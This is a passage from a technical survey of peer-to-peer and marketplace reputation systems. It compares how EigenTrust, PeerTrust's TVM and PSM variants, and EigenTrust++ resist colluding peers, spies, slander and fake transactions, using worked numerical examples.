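Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) repeated the attacks on the same simulation platform in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Their results show what proportion of all downloads the spies spoiled, which a count of bad downloads does not show. Their network had 100 good peers and 5 pre-trusted peers, and good peers made mistakes 2% of the time. They ran each experiment six times for 50 cycles and excluded the first 15 cycles from the results. The table gives the percentage of downloads that were inauthentic under EigenTrust. In the last column, the malicious peers include the spies.

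| Malicious peers | A: independent | B: collective | C: camouflage | D: spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 23% |
| 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 14% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% |

The first two columns confirm the 2003 result. Even when half the network belonged to a collective that sent only bad files, nine out of ten downloads were good. But spies and their accomplices, making up only a tenth of the network, caused more bad downloads than a plain collective making up 70% of it. The claim that EigenTrust resists attack at 70% therefore holds only for attackers that don't try to earn trust.

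Donato and colleagues also tried a variant, model G, in which the spies' accomplices gave some of their trust to good peers. They expected this to make the group harder to detect. Against EigenTrust alone, it weakened the attack. With 50% malicious peers, bad downloads fell from 56% to 36%. As in the formula with h, trust that the group gave away was no longer available to its own members.

Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) moved the test from file sharing to consumer-to-consumer marketplaces such as eBay. They simulated 100 users, of whom 10 were attackers and 32 were pre-trusted. Buyer and seller rated each other after every sale. Buyers looked for a seller among people they had dealt with before half the time, and among strangers the other half. In both cases, they were more likely to choose a seller with a higher trust score. Because few people buy from a seller with no history, the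 attackers behaved like everyone else for the first 50 of 100 transactions before starting their attack.

The researchers tracked whether the attackers' average trust score fell, rather than counting bad purchases. The scores of independent attackers fell steadily. The score of a plain collective rose sharply at first and then declined, though not to zero. This fits the trapping mechanism. The collective began its attack with positive ratings from honest buyers, multiplied them by directing trust to its own members, and then lost them as those buyers received defective goods. The scores of attackers who used camouflage, delivering properly half of the time, rose quickly and stayed high, as did those of groups in which half the members were spies. On this measure, EigenTrust failed to detect either attack.

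Suzuki and colleagues also simulated two attacks in which camouflaged attackers or spy groups gave honest ratings some of the time. They took the definitions from earlier work, including *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019), a survey by Fan, Liu and colleagues that calls these attacks models E and F. (Kamvar and colleagues used the same letters for a Sybil attack and for peers that occasionally spread a virus.) Unlike in the previous attacks, the attackers' scores swung up and down without settling. Suzuki and colleagues suggested that a platform could catch such groups by looking for unusually variable scores. But an attacker can avoid the swings by never rating honestly, which the simulation had already shown keeps the score high.

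This study is weaker evidence than the two file-sharing simulations. It reports one set of parameters, and each simulation stops after 100 transactions, which leaves little time for honest buyers to discover a cheat. If the count of 100 covers the whole network, many users would hardly have traded. Its description of EigenTrust also omits the restart, although the list of settings includes pre-trusted users. If the simulation omitted the restart too, it tested EigenTrust without its main protection against collectives. The study's agreement with Donato and colleagues on spies is still some evidence, because the two teams modelled different markets and measured different outcomes.

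### Ways to limit a group's gain

In *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2004) studied how groups of web pages inflate their PageRank by linking to one another. They defined a group's amplification factor as its total score divided by the score that flows into it from outside, and proved that this factor cannot exceed 1/a.

The four-peer network reaches this limit. B directs 0.0656 to X, but the restart takes a fifth of it, so 0.0525 arrives in each round. Together X and Y hold 0.262, five times that amount, which matches the limit of 1/0.2. The bound holds for every group, whatever its size or organisation. How much protection it gives depends on how the scores are distributed. A fivefold gain does not take an obscure peer to the top of the network, but where most peers have similarly low scores, it can move one past a large share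 of them.

The bound also suggests a way to find colluders. When the restart weight a falls, the score of a closed group rises roughly in line with 1/a, while most other scores change less or fall. In the table above, lowering a from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the share of X and Y from 10% to 46% and lowers the scores of A and B. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed computing the scores several times with different restart weights and measuring how closely each member's score follows 1/a. Their method, called adaptive restart, then gives members whose scores follow 1/a closely a higher restart weight of their own, so that more of the trust they would pass on goes back to the restart.

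In the four-peer network, raising the restart weight of X and Y to 0.5 while leaving A and B at 0.2 cuts the pair's share from 26% to 12%. Raising it to 0.5 for all four peers would cut the share further, to 6%, but would also weaken every honest recommendation, whereas the adaptive version does not weaken A's and B's.

The adaptive restart also lowers the trust of honest peers whose ratings resemble those of colluders. Judging by the ratings alone, X and Y could be two collectors of rare recordings who download almost everything from each other and are satisfied with all of it. Their scores would respond to a in exactly the same way, and the adaptive restart would still cut their share by half. File sharing produces many such clusters, because people with the same tastes tend to download from one another. The peers that a cluster recommends lose trust as well. The network also has to repeat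 the whole calculation for each restart weight, which requires more messages between peers.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, avoided the need to identify suspects. They observed that two web pages can often multiply their PageRank by 3 to 4 at typical restart weights by linking only to each other. PageRank counts every visit, and a visitor to either page returns two steps later unless a restart occurs first. With a = 0.15, a visitor who reaches one of these pages visits it 3.6 times on average before the next restart.

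Their alternative counts only the first visit. A peer's reputation becomes the probability that a visitor who sets out from the restart reaches the peer before the next restart. In the four-peer network the visitor sets out from A and reaches B with probability 0.8. From B, it moves to X with probability 0.16 or back to A with probability 0.64, in which case it starts over. If p is the probability of reaching X, then:

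p = 0.8 (0.16 + 0.64 p)

The solution is p = 0.262. X's ratings no longer affect its own score, because the visitor's path until it reaches X depends only on other peers. X can still help Y, whose reputation is 0.8 × 0.262 = 0.210 when X recommends it and zero otherwise.

Hopcroft and Sheldon proved limits on this kind of help. One peer can never add more to another's reputation than its own reputation, and it cannot overtake a peer at least twice as reputable by changing its ratings. B's reputation of 0.8 is three times that of X, so X cannot pass B by changing its ratings. The same limits apply to a group treated as a single member. The method takes more computation than ordinary PageRank because it samples many random walks in addition to running one PageRank calculation.

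Neither method deals with the spies' main strength, which is that they deserve their good ratings as providers. If Z stands between B and X, the new measure gives Z a reputation of 0.262, and X still gets 0.210 through Z's recommendation. EigenTrust++ tries to block this route by letting less trust pass between peers whose ratings disagree. Donato and colleagues instead use the negative ratings that EigenTrust throws away.

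They defined two new measures, badness and dishonesty. A peer's badness is the sum of the negative opinions about it, each normalised in the same way as local trust and weighted by the rater's global trust. This exposes peers that send bad files, but spies have a badness of zero. To catch them, a peer's dishonesty is defined as the total badness of the peers it has rated, so a spy that vouches for many cheats scores very high. Taken literally, this definition would also penalise an honest requester for giving a cheat a bad rating, so the measure makes sense only if it counts just positive ratings. The network then avoids peers whose badness or dishonesty exceeds a threshold.

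Combined with EigenTrust, these measures kept inauthentic downloads at 2% to 3% in all four original attacks, even with 70% malicious peers. Under EigenTrust alone, the spy attack resulted in 60% inauthentic downloads. When Donato and colleagues had the attackers send inauthentic files but rate others honestly, which lowers their dishonesty score, inauthentic downloads rose to at most 13%.

The thresholds can hurt honest peers, who make mistakes and sometimes trust the wrong provider, so their badness and dishonesty scores are not exactly zero. Donato and colleagues found that setting the threshold at the network's average penalised many good peers when there were few malicious ones. They kept the share of such errors below 3% by adjusting the thresholds carefully, but they had no general rule for setting them and left that to later work. They also left open what happens when a group uses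 negative ratings to discredit honest peers. EigenTrust limits such slander by ignoring distrust, and a spy with a high score would be well placed to exploit any system that reintroduces it.

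## How PeerTrust weighs each rating by who gave it

PeerTrust's weighted average counts both good and bad ratings. Its protection against false ratings depends on how it measures a rater's credibility. Xiong and Liu's TVM variant bases credibility on the rater's own trust value, and their PSM variant bases it on how similar past ratings are.

### Five inputs and one formula

In PeerTrust both partners rate each other after a transaction, whereas in EigenTrust only the downloader rates. To evaluate a peer u, PeerTrust combines five inputs:

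- Satisfaction, S(u,i), is the rating that u received for its i-th transaction, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The number of transactions, I(u), covers u's dealings with all other peers in a recent period.
- Credibility, Cr(p(u,i)), is the weight of the peer that gave the rating. Here p(u,i) stands for u's partner in the i-th transaction.
- The transaction context factor, TF(u,i), can give some transactions more weight, for example expensive ones.
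- The community context factor, CF(u), adjusts the score for reasons specific to the community, for example to reward peers that submit ratings.

The general formula is:

T(u) = α Σᵢ S(u,i) × Cr(p(u,i)) × TF(u,i) + β CF(u)

The sum runs over u's transactions, from i = 1 to I(u). The weights α and β set the relative importance of the ratings and the community factor. Xiong and Liu argued that every community needs the first three inputs, but that the context factors are optional. Setting TF and α to 1 and β to 0 turns off the context factors.

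The formula printed in 2004 adds up the weighted ratings without dividing the total. A peer with 100 perfect ratings from raters with a credibility of 0.9 would score 90, and every further good deal would raise its score. Xiong and Liu had criticised eBay's sum for the same fault. But their text calls this part of the formula a weighted average, and both variants include the division, so its omission here is probably a notation error.

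The formula has to divide by the total credibility of the ratings. The first version of the model, in Xiong and Liu's *A Reputation-Based Trust Model for Peer-to-Peer eCommerce Communities* (2003), divided by the number of transactions instead. This stops the score from growing, but it fails when credibility is itself a trust value that the network computes in repeated rounds. If every rating were 0.95, each round would multiply every score by 0.95, and all would shrink towards zero. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu's *TrustGuard* (2005), which builds on PeerTrust, includes the division by total credibility in its definition of credibility.

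Both PeerTrust variants infer a peer's credibility from ratings the network already has. They don't ask peers to rate one another's ratings, because Xiong and Liu thought this would only complicate the problem.

### TVM: trusting the ratings of trusted peers

In TVM, a rater's credibility is its own trust value:

T(u) = Σᵢ S(u,i) T(p(u,i)) / Σⱼ T(p(u,j))

The top of the fraction adds up u's ratings, each multiplied by the rater's trust value. The bottom adds up the raters' trust values, once for each transaction. Since each peer's trust value depends on other peers' trust values, PeerTrust starts by giving all peers the same default value and repeats the calculation until the values hardly change.

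For example, suppose A and B are honest, while M cheats and lies in its ratings. Each has dealt once with each of the others. A and B rate each other 1 and rate M 0, while M rates both of them 0. In the first round all raters count equally, so A and B each average 0.5 and M gets 0. In the second round M's ratings have no weight, so A and B rise to 1. The size of the default trust value makes no difference, because doubling every trust value doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

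The outcome is less clear when the two sides are equal in number. Suppose there are two honest peers and two liars, and the liars rate each other 1 and the honest peers 0. Three lists of scores satisfy the formula: the honest peers can have 1 and the liars 0, the liars can have 1 and the honest peers 0, or all four can have 1/3. If the calculation starts from equal values, it settles on 1/3 for everyone. Adding one peer to either side would tip the result in that side's favor. In Xiong and Liu's simulations without collusion, TVM likewise misclassified good peers as bad once more than half the network was malicious.

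EigenTrust uses its pre-trusted peers to decide between such groups. Xiong and Liu objected that a network may not have any peers it can trust from the start. But without pre-trusted peers, TVM has nothing outside a group to check its members' ratings against. If X and Y deal only with each other and always rate each other 1, the formula gives X a score of T(Y) / T(Y) = 1, and likewise for Y. Under EigenTrust both would score zero, because no chain of positive ratings leads to them from a pre-trusted peer.

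This happens because TVM compares a peer's raters only with one another. If all the raters have a trust value of 0.01, the low values cancel out and their ratings count as much as if every value were 1. If all the values are zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

### PSM: trusting raters who agree with you

PSM drops the assumption that good providers are honest raters. To judge a rater v, the evaluator w looks at the peers that both have dealt with. For each such peer x, it takes the average rating that v gave x and the average that w gave x, and squares the difference. The similarity of v and w is then:

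Sim(v,w) = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences / number of common peers)

The square root is the root-mean-square difference between the two peers' ratings. It is 0 if they always agree and 1 if they contradict each other completely, so similarity runs from 1 down to 0. Squaring makes large disagreements count for more. A rater that agrees perfectly with w about one common peer and contradicts w completely about another has a similarity of 0.29, while one that differs from w by 0.5 on both has a similarity of 0.5.

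The trust value of u, as w sees it, is the average of u's ratings weighted by similarity:

T(u,w) = Σᵢ S(u,i) Sim(p(u,i),w) / Σⱼ Sim(p(u,j),w)

Suppose peer w has never dealt with peer u but finds ratings of u from v, an honest peer, and m, an accomplice of u. Peers w, v and m have all dealt with two other peers, x and y.

| | Average rating of x | Average rating of y | Similarity to w | Rating of u |
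|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | | |
| v | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A plain average of the two ratings of u would be 0.5. PSM gives:

T(u,w) = (0.9 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.36

Another evaluator can reach a different result from the same ratings. If z has had mixed experiences with x and y and rated both 0.5, its similarity to v is 0.6 and its similarity to m is 1. For z, u's trust value is 1 / 1.6 ≈ 0.63. In EigenTrust, w and z would get the same global trust value for u.

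A PeerTrust value can also be interpreted without comparing it to other peers' values, unlike an EigenTrust value, which is a share of a fixed total. Xiong and Liu interpret the weighted average as the predicted likelihood that the next transaction will succeed. A value of 0.36 is therefore a warning even if every other available provider has a lower one.

Xiong and Liu expected PSM to defend well against collusion, because colluders usually rate one another well and everyone else badly. A rater that gave x a 0 and y a 1 would have zero similarity to w, so its praise of u would have no weight.

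Attackers can avoid such open contradictions, for example by praising everybody. Suppose w and a rater have both rated the same 100 peers, and w gave 96 of them a 1 and the other 4 a 0. If the rater gave all of them a 1, the root-mean-square difference is √0.04 = 0.2, so the similarity is 0.8. The similarity rises as cheats become rarer, which makes indiscriminate praise more credible.

A more careful attacker rates every peer honestly except u. Since w has never dealt with u, u is not among the peers they have in common, and the attacker's similarity to w can still be 1, the maximum. PSM measures how honestly a rater has rated peers that w already knows, but w uses it to weigh ratings of peers it does not know. Any peer that wants to evaluate another can also look up past ratings, so an attacker could see how w rated its partners, deal with the same partners and copy the ratings.

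### Ten ratings from one peer

Both variants attach weight to each transaction, so a rater that deals with u more often has more influence on u's score. If m reports ten transactions with u, all rated 1, the result for w becomes:

T(u,w) = (0.9 × 0 + 10 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.9 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.85

u's score rises from 0.36 to 0.85, although w has learned nothing new about m's honesty. Two reports from m would be enough to lift the score above 0.5. PSM's weighting makes little difference here, since a plain average of the eleven ratings would be 0.91. Lower credibility slows this attack, but only a similarity of zero stops it. At a similarity of 0.1, m would need 51 reports to raise u's score to 0.85.

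EigenTrust limits this effect by giving each rater a fixed amount of trust to divide. Ten good reports from m instead of one would give u a larger share of m's trust, unless u were the only peer that m rated positively and so already had all of it.

Counting every transaction makes sense when the transactions are real, because a customer who has bought from a seller ten times knows more than one who has bought once. But accomplices can invent transactions. TrustGuard partly addresses this by accepting a rating only with a transaction proof, a description of the deal and its time that the other partner has signed. The partners exchange these proofs before they start the transaction. Requiring proof keeps a malicious peer from flooding a stranger with ratings for deals that never took place.

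However, two accomplices will sign proofs for each other. Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on credibility weighting to deal with it. But they too apply the weight to each transaction, so in the example m and u could sign ten proofs and still reach 0.85.

A simple change would be to average each rater's reports about u before weighting them. PSM already does this when it compares two raters' opinions of a common peer. The score in the example would then stay at 0.36 however many deals m reported. But a regular customer's long experience would count no more than a single purchase, and an attacker could get around the limit by creating more identities.

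### What low ratings do

A rating of 0 adds nothing to the top of the fraction but adds the rater's credibility to the bottom, so it lowers the average. EigenTrust instead raises a negative record to zero, which treats it the same as no record.

This makes PeerTrust better at catching traders who cheat often. If all ratings are honest and all raters equally credible, a trader who cheats in one deal in four scores 0.75, however many deals they make. The three providers that Fan and colleagues used to criticise EigenTrust, each with 20 more good downloads than bad, would score 0.50, 0.56 and 1.

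Like the proposed corrections to EigenTrust's local trust, this average does not show how much evidence it is based on. Xiong and Liu suggested attaching to the score a confidence value based on the number of transactions and how much the ratings vary. They also suggested using α and β to give a peer a default score until it has enough ratings. They gave no formula for the confidence value and did not say how many ratings would be enough.

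Because low ratings count, false ones can hurt honest peers. Suppose an honest provider has 20 ratings of 1 from raters with a credibility of 0.9. Slanderers with a credibility of 0.5 then add ten ratings of 0:

T = (20 × 0.9) / (20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.78

Without the weighting, the score would fall further, to 0.67. But two more false ratings would lower the weighted score to 0.75, the same as the score of the trader who cheats a quarter of the time. In EigenTrust, the slanderers could only withhold their own trust from the provider. The damage from a lower score depends on the setting, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that even a little negative feedback can severely harm a member's business where large sums are at stake.

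In TVM, slandering a peer also weakens its complaints about others, because its trust value is its credibility as a rater. Hoffman and colleagues describe cheats who, for this reason, slander the peers that gave them bad ratings. PSM does not have this weakness, because false ratings of v's service do not change how closely v's past ratings agree with w's.

Neither variant can do much about slanderers who otherwise behave well, because these peers have high trust values as providers and their other ratings agree with everyone else's. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a slander campaign against a single victim can look just like honest complaints about a peer that deserves them.

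### When two peers have no acquaintances in common

PSM's similarity formula divides by the number of common peers. If w and v have no peers in common, the formula divides zero by zero and the similarity is undefined. Xiong and Liu give no default for this case. EigenTrust++ reuses the formula, including the division.

The gap hardly mattered in Xiong and Liu's simulations, where most experiments had 128 peers with about 100 recent transactions each. If those peers choose partners at random, two of them have about 38 acquaintances in common. With the same number of transactions per peer in a network of 10,000, two peers have one on average, and 37% of pairs have none. In a network of 100,000, about 90% of pairs have none. In a network the size of KaZaA, which had three million active users, about one pair in 300 would have any.

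Real networks are less sparse than this calculation suggests, because people with similar tastes tend to deal with the same providers and popular providers serve many peers. But a small overlap is also a problem. Suppose v and w have rated only one peer in common, ratings are either 0 or 1, and that peer cheats half the time. If v received a good file and w a bad one, their similarity is zero, and w disregards everything v reports, although both rated honestly. The formula also treats a rater that agrees with w about one peer the same as a rater that agrees about fifty.

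The default credibility can decide the outcome. Suppose that in the example m had no acquaintances in common with w. If w gave such raters a credibility of 0, u would score 0. With a default of 0.5, u would score 0.36 as before, and with a default of 1 it would score 0.53. A higher default gives honest strangers more influence, but it also gives liars influence they haven't earned.

A newcomer that has dealt with nobody has no ratings of its own to compare with a rater's. If it gives every rater the same positive default, the weights cancel out and PSM becomes a plain average. The newcomer then has no protection from false ratings when it most depends on what others report.

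This gap also helps colluders such as X and Y, who deal only with each other. An outsider w that has dealt with neither has no acquaintances in common with Y, the only peer that has rated X. Any positive default then gives X a perfect score, because Y's weight cancels out of the fraction. A default of zero leaves X without a score, which is safer here, but it would do the same to an honest newcomer whose only customers so far have no acquaintances in common with w.

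Hoffman and colleagues note that members who rarely deal with the same partners twice can't rely only on their own experience, because they would have no record of most providers. These members therefore need other members' ratings, and have to judge the raters.

In the 2005 dissertation *Resilient Reputation and Trust Management*, Xiong, one of PeerTrust's designers, listed sparse ratings among the weaknesses of reputation systems and developed a way to infer the missing similarities. *Countering Feedback Sparsity and Manipulation in Reputation Systems* (Xiong, Liu and Ahamad, 2008) treated sparse ratings and false ones as closely related problems. When ratings are scarce, an evaluator has less evidence for recognising a liar, and each false rating has a greater effect on the average.

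Recommender systems, which suggest films or products using ratings from users with similar tastes, have the same shortage. In *Integrating Trust and Similarity to Ameliorate the Data Sparsity and Cold Start*, Guo proposed merging the ratings of a user's trusted neighbours into a new profile for that user. In PSM, w could similarly borrow ratings from peers it trusts, which would give it more acquaintances in common with other raters.

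A peer could also infer similarity through an intermediary. If w agrees closely with z, and z agrees closely with v, then w might treat v as credible even if w and v have rated none of the same peers. But this would bring back the chains of trust that spies exploit in EigenTrust. A malicious z could agree with w about the peers they both know and with an accomplice about everyone else, which would give the accomplice credibility it could not get from w directly.

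## Tests of credibility weighting when raters lie or collude

EigenTrust and TVM both assume that peers who provide good service also rate others honestly. This assumption held in the simulated network used for the PeerTrust experiments, where every good provider rated honestly and every cheat lied. TVM still failed when the liars were in the majority or invented transactions with one another. Fan and colleagues, including PeerTrust co-author Ling Liu, later tested EigenTrust with good providers who sometimes lied, then combined it with PSM's similarity measure to create EigenTrust++.

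### The PeerTrust experiments

Xiong and Liu simulated 128 peers, 25% of them malicious except in experiments that varied that share. Good peers always cooperated. Malicious peers cheated in every transaction and reversed their ratings, giving 0 to partners who cooperated and 1 to partners who cheated. In the colluding setting, they also made "numerous" fake transactions with each other and rated each one 1. Xiong and Liu compared TVM and PSM with a plain average of the ratings.

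The first experiment measured accuracy. Peers dealt with one another at random until each had completed about 100 transactions, and then a good peer computed every peer's trust value. The error was the root-mean-square difference between these values and the peers' true likelihood of cooperating, which was 1 for good peers and 0 for malicious ones.

Without collusion, the error of the plain average grew almost in proportion to the share of malicious peers. TVM stayed accurate as long as that share was below 50%. Above 50%, its error jumped to 100% because it rated every good peer as completely untrustworthy and every malicious peer as completely trustworthy. PSM remained accurate even when most peers were malicious. With collusion, TVM and the plain average failed even when very few peers were malicious, while PSM remained accurate.

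A second experiment tested how well peers could use the scores to choose partners. Good peers requested transactions, 5% of the network answered each request, and the requester chose the peer with the highest trust value. Without collusion, nearly 100% of transactions succeeded even with the plain average. Its values were inaccurate, but they still ranked good peers above malicious ones, which was all requesters needed.

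With collusion, the success rate under TVM and the plain average was 0. A requester choosing at random would have succeeded about three times in four, so using these scores was worse than having no trust system. PSM still clearly helped.

The rate of exactly 0 is puzzling. Five percent of 128 peers is about six, and if six random peers answer each request, about 17% of requests receive no malicious answer. Those transactions should succeed under any scoring method. The colluders may have answered every request, or requesters may have chosen from the whole network. Xiong and Liu do not discuss the discrepancy. Either way, the scores must have ranked colluders above good peers.

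### Why a majority of liars turns TVM upside down

A simplified calculation shows where the jump at 50% comes from. Let g be the share of good peers in a large network and b the share of malicious ones, so that g + b = 1. All peers deal with each other equally often. Every good peer has the same trust value, G, and every malicious peer has the same value, M.

A good peer receives ratings of 1 from good raters and 0 from malicious ones. A malicious peer receives the opposite. One round of TVM therefore gives:

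new G = gG / (gG + bM)

new M = bM / (gG + bM)

Dividing the first line by the second shows that each round multiplies the ratio of G to M by g/b. With 25% malicious peers, g/b is 3. From equal starting values, the first round gives G = 0.75 and M = 0.25, the second 0.9 and 0.1, and the third 0.96 and 0.04. With 55% malicious peers, g/b is 0.82, so the ratio shrinks in every round until the good peers have a trust value of 0 and the malicious peers have 1.

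The first round is the plain average, because all raters start with the same weight. Each later round increases the advantage the average gave one side. TVM therefore ranks the two groups in the same order as the plain average, but with a wider gap between their scores. This makes it more accurate than the average when honest peers are in the majority and less accurate when they are not. With 60% malicious peers, the plain average has an error of 0.6 and TVM has an error of 1.

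The calculation also shows that TVM works slowly when the two sides are nearly equal. G grows to more than 100 times M within five rounds when 25% of peers are malicious, but this takes 23 rounds when 45% are.

### Why a few colluders can be enough

Fake transactions change the result because TVM counts every transaction separately. Suppose that for each ordinary transaction, a malicious peer also reports n fake ones with its accomplices, all rated 1. The formula for G stays the same, while the formula for M becomes:

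new M = (b + n)M / (gG + (b + n)M)

When the network has almost reached the correct result, with G close to 1 and M close to 0, each further round multiplies M by about (b + n)/g. If n is greater than g − b, this factor exceeds 1, so M grows again, TVM can no longer settle on the correct scores, and the colluders keep some trust. Because g − b is always less than 1, one fake transaction for each ordinary one is enough for a group of any size.

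The group needs more fake transactions to rank above good peers. In the plain average, good peers score g and malicious peers score (b + n)/(1 + n), so the malicious peers rank higher when n exceeds (g − b)/b. TVM has the same threshold, because when both groups have equal trust values, the weights cancel and TVM gives the plain average.

| Malicious peers | Fake transactions per ordinary one needed to keep some trust under TVM | Needed to outrank good peers under TVM or the plain average |
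|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With 25% malicious peers and three fake transactions for each ordinary one, TVM settles at 0.72 for good peers and 0.83 for malicious ones. A requester that always picks the highest score will then choose a malicious peer whenever one is available. These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct the PeerTrust simulation, but they explain why TVM and the plain average both failed. Weighting ratings by trust does not increase the number of fake transactions colluders need to score higher than good peers.

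EigenTrust's normalisation and restart would prevent this kind of failure. Xiong and Liu did not test EigenTrust, so TVM's failure is not direct evidence against it.

### Repeat tests of PSM

PSM succeeded in these experiments partly because the liars were easy to recognise. A malicious peer that reverses every rating has zero similarity to an honest evaluator, so its fake transactions carry no weight.

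Xiong and Liu also tested malicious peers that cheated and lied only part of the time. TVM and PSM both became slightly less accurate, and the drop was larger with collusion. If a rater reverses a random 10% of its ratings, and each rating covers one transaction with a consistently good or bad peer, its similarity to an honest evaluator is about 1 − √0.1 = 0.68, so it keeps most of its influence.

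Srivatsa and colleagues repeated the comparison in their TrustGuard experiments, with about 1,024 peers, and found the same pattern. Even a few colluders strongly affected the plain average and TVM, but not PSM. They claimed resistance only to "random shilling attacks" (shilling means submitting false ratings) and left other kinds to future work. The test was not independent, since the team included both designers of PeerTrust.

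*Globally Decoupled Reputations for Large Distributed Networks* (Swamynathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2007) compared four methods in a network of 100 peers: PSM, a plain average, weighting raters by their reputation as providers, and the paper's own scheme. Weighting by provider reputation worked well while consistently malicious peers were a minority, but its error rose sharply once they exceeded half the network. It also performed poorly when a quarter of the peers cheated and lied only part of the time. PSM had a low error in both tests.

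Their own scheme gives each peer a second reputation for its ratings. After a transaction, the requester compares its experience with the earlier ratings of the same provider. It marks raters who agree with it as reliable and the others as unreliable, and its own reputation as a rater determines how much these marks count. Unlike PSM, the scheme produces one credibility value per rater for the whole network, so an evaluator who shares no acquaintances with the rater can still use it. The scheme was almost as accurate as PSM, with a slight increase in error when malicious peers were the majority.

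Their results differ from those of Xiong and Liu in that neither method let colluders rise to the top. With 10 colluders among 100 peers and high rates of collusion, the colluders' average reputation stayed below about 0.1 under the new scheme and at about twice that when provider reputation determined the weights. A likely reason is that Swamynathan and colleagues counted only the most recent rating from each partner, so each colluder could receive at most nine favourable ratings from the others, however many transactions they invented. This supports averaging each rater's reports before weighting them, although their formula for provider reputation also differs from TVM in dividing by the number of raters instead of the raters' total weight.

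If a system keeps a separate reputation for ratings, attackers can manipulate that too. When liars outnumber the honest raters of a little-known provider, a newcomer can't tell which side to believe. *RepTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2008) described an attack on feedback-based reputation systems that could distort the scores of both users and the items they rated. In evaluations based partly on real data, it took less effort than other known attacks with similar goals.

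Swamynathan and colleagues also checked whether PSM would have enough data in a real network. In a sample of 15.5 million pairs of Maze users, 92% had no partner in common, so PSM would have had no basis for comparing them. About 4% had one partner in common and about 2% had two.

### EigenTrust when good providers lie

Fan and colleagues tested the shared assumption. They reran the original EigenTrust attacks but let good providers reverse some of their ratings. When none were reversed, they obtained nearly the same results as Kamvar and colleagues. They then raised the share of reversed ratings from good providers in steps to 40%, for both independent malicious peers (threat model A) and a plain malicious collective (threat model B).

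The share of inauthentic downloads rose quickly with each step. At 40% dishonest ratings, EigenTrust did worse than random choice when 10% to 30% of peers were malicious. With more malicious peers, it did only slightly better than random choice, which also produced more inauthentic downloads as the share of malicious peers grew.

The likely cause is that malicious peers no longer need to send good files to gain trust. A requester that reverses 40% of its ratings has a 40% chance of recording its first bad download from a peer as satisfactory. After five bad downloads from the same peer, there is still a 32% chance that at least three of the ratings are positive, which leaves that peer with positive local trust. In threat model B, these mistaken ratings give the malicious collective trust from outside peers, which it otherwise lacks.

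This test is severe because all good providers gave wrong ratings at random 40% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A provider who lied only about competitors would spoil far fewer ratings. The experiment is stronger evidence that EigenTrust depends on accurate ratings than that it would fail in a community with a few jealous providers.

Fan and colleagues also found that running EigenTrust for more rounds helped attackers who used camouflage (threat model C). In a simulated network where 27% of peers were malicious, the share of inauthentic downloads increased with more rounds. When the malicious peers sent authentic files 90% of the time, they ended up with higher scores than good peers.

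The four-peer network used earlier to explain collusion shows why. The colluders X and Y start with no trust. At a restart weight of 0.2, they hold 13% of all trust after two rounds, 19% after four and 23% after six, and their final share is 26%. Trust takes time to reach a group and accumulate there. But stopping early is a poor defence, because honest peers far from the pre-trusted ones also need several rounds to receive any trust. In a ten-peer example from Fan and colleagues, one peer receives its first trust only in the third round.

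### What EigenTrust++ changes

EigenTrust++ changes the original method in three ways. First, it bases local trust on the fraction of satisfactory downloads, the success ratio described earlier.

The second adds PSM's similarity measure to the shares of trust. EigenTrust++ multiplies a peer's normalised local trust in each provider by how similar the two peers' past ratings are, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose A trusts B and Z equally as providers, so each has a share of 0.5. If A's similarity to B is 0.9 and its similarity to Z is 0.3, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, and the new shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Z loses half its trust even though its files are as good as B's. This weakens spies whose false ratings make them less similar to honest peers.

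The third change uses a threshold to stop trust from reaching some peers. EigenTrust++ gives each link between two peers a combined weight of 15% local trust and 85% similarity. Starting from a set of active peers, it activates another peer if the weights of its links from active peers add up to at least the threshold. Trust then flows only to active peers. In the example, if only A is active, the combined weight is 0.84 for B and 0.33 for Z, so with a threshold of 0.5, A would pass trust to B and none to Z. Fan and colleagues suggest either a threshold of 0.5 or a random one for each peer, but give no rule for choosing between them. A random threshold will sometimes exclude honest peers or admit spies.

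Fan and colleagues tested the similarity weights and the threshold method separately, in a setup like that of the original EigenTrust experiments. Each greatly reduced inauthentic downloads under threat models C and D, the attacks with camouflage and spies. They plot these reductions but don't give numbers. Under threat models A and B, where EigenTrust already worked well, the new method did about as well.

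These comparisons do not repeat the test that Fan and colleagues used to criticise EigenTrust, in which good providers rate dishonestly. Similarity weights might help less in that test. If all good peers reverse 40% of their ratings at random, they disagree with one another about half the time, so similarity no longer separates them clearly from malicious raters.

### Liars who agree about everything else

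EigenTrust++ inherits PSM's weakness against colluders who lie only about the peer they want to promote. Suppose 20 honest raters each give a cheat, u, a rating of 0, and ten accomplices each give it a 1. The evaluator w has never dealt with u, and all 30 raters have a similarity of 0.9 to w. Because the weights are equal, they cancel, and PSM gives u a score of 10/30 = 0.33, the plain average.

Peer w discovers the lie only if it deals with u and is cheated. Even then, the penalty is small. If w and an accomplice have 38 common acquaintances, including u, and disagree only about u, their similarity falls from 1 to 0.84. An accomplice that has lied about ten of the 38 still has a similarity of 0.49, so it can promote several cheats before it loses most of its influence.

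In EigenTrust++, the same behaviour would let a spy keep its full share of trust. If Z's similarity to A were also 0.9, Z would receive as much trust as B and pass the same threshold. Z and its accomplice can also rate their common acquaintances identically, which makes the link between them look reliable.

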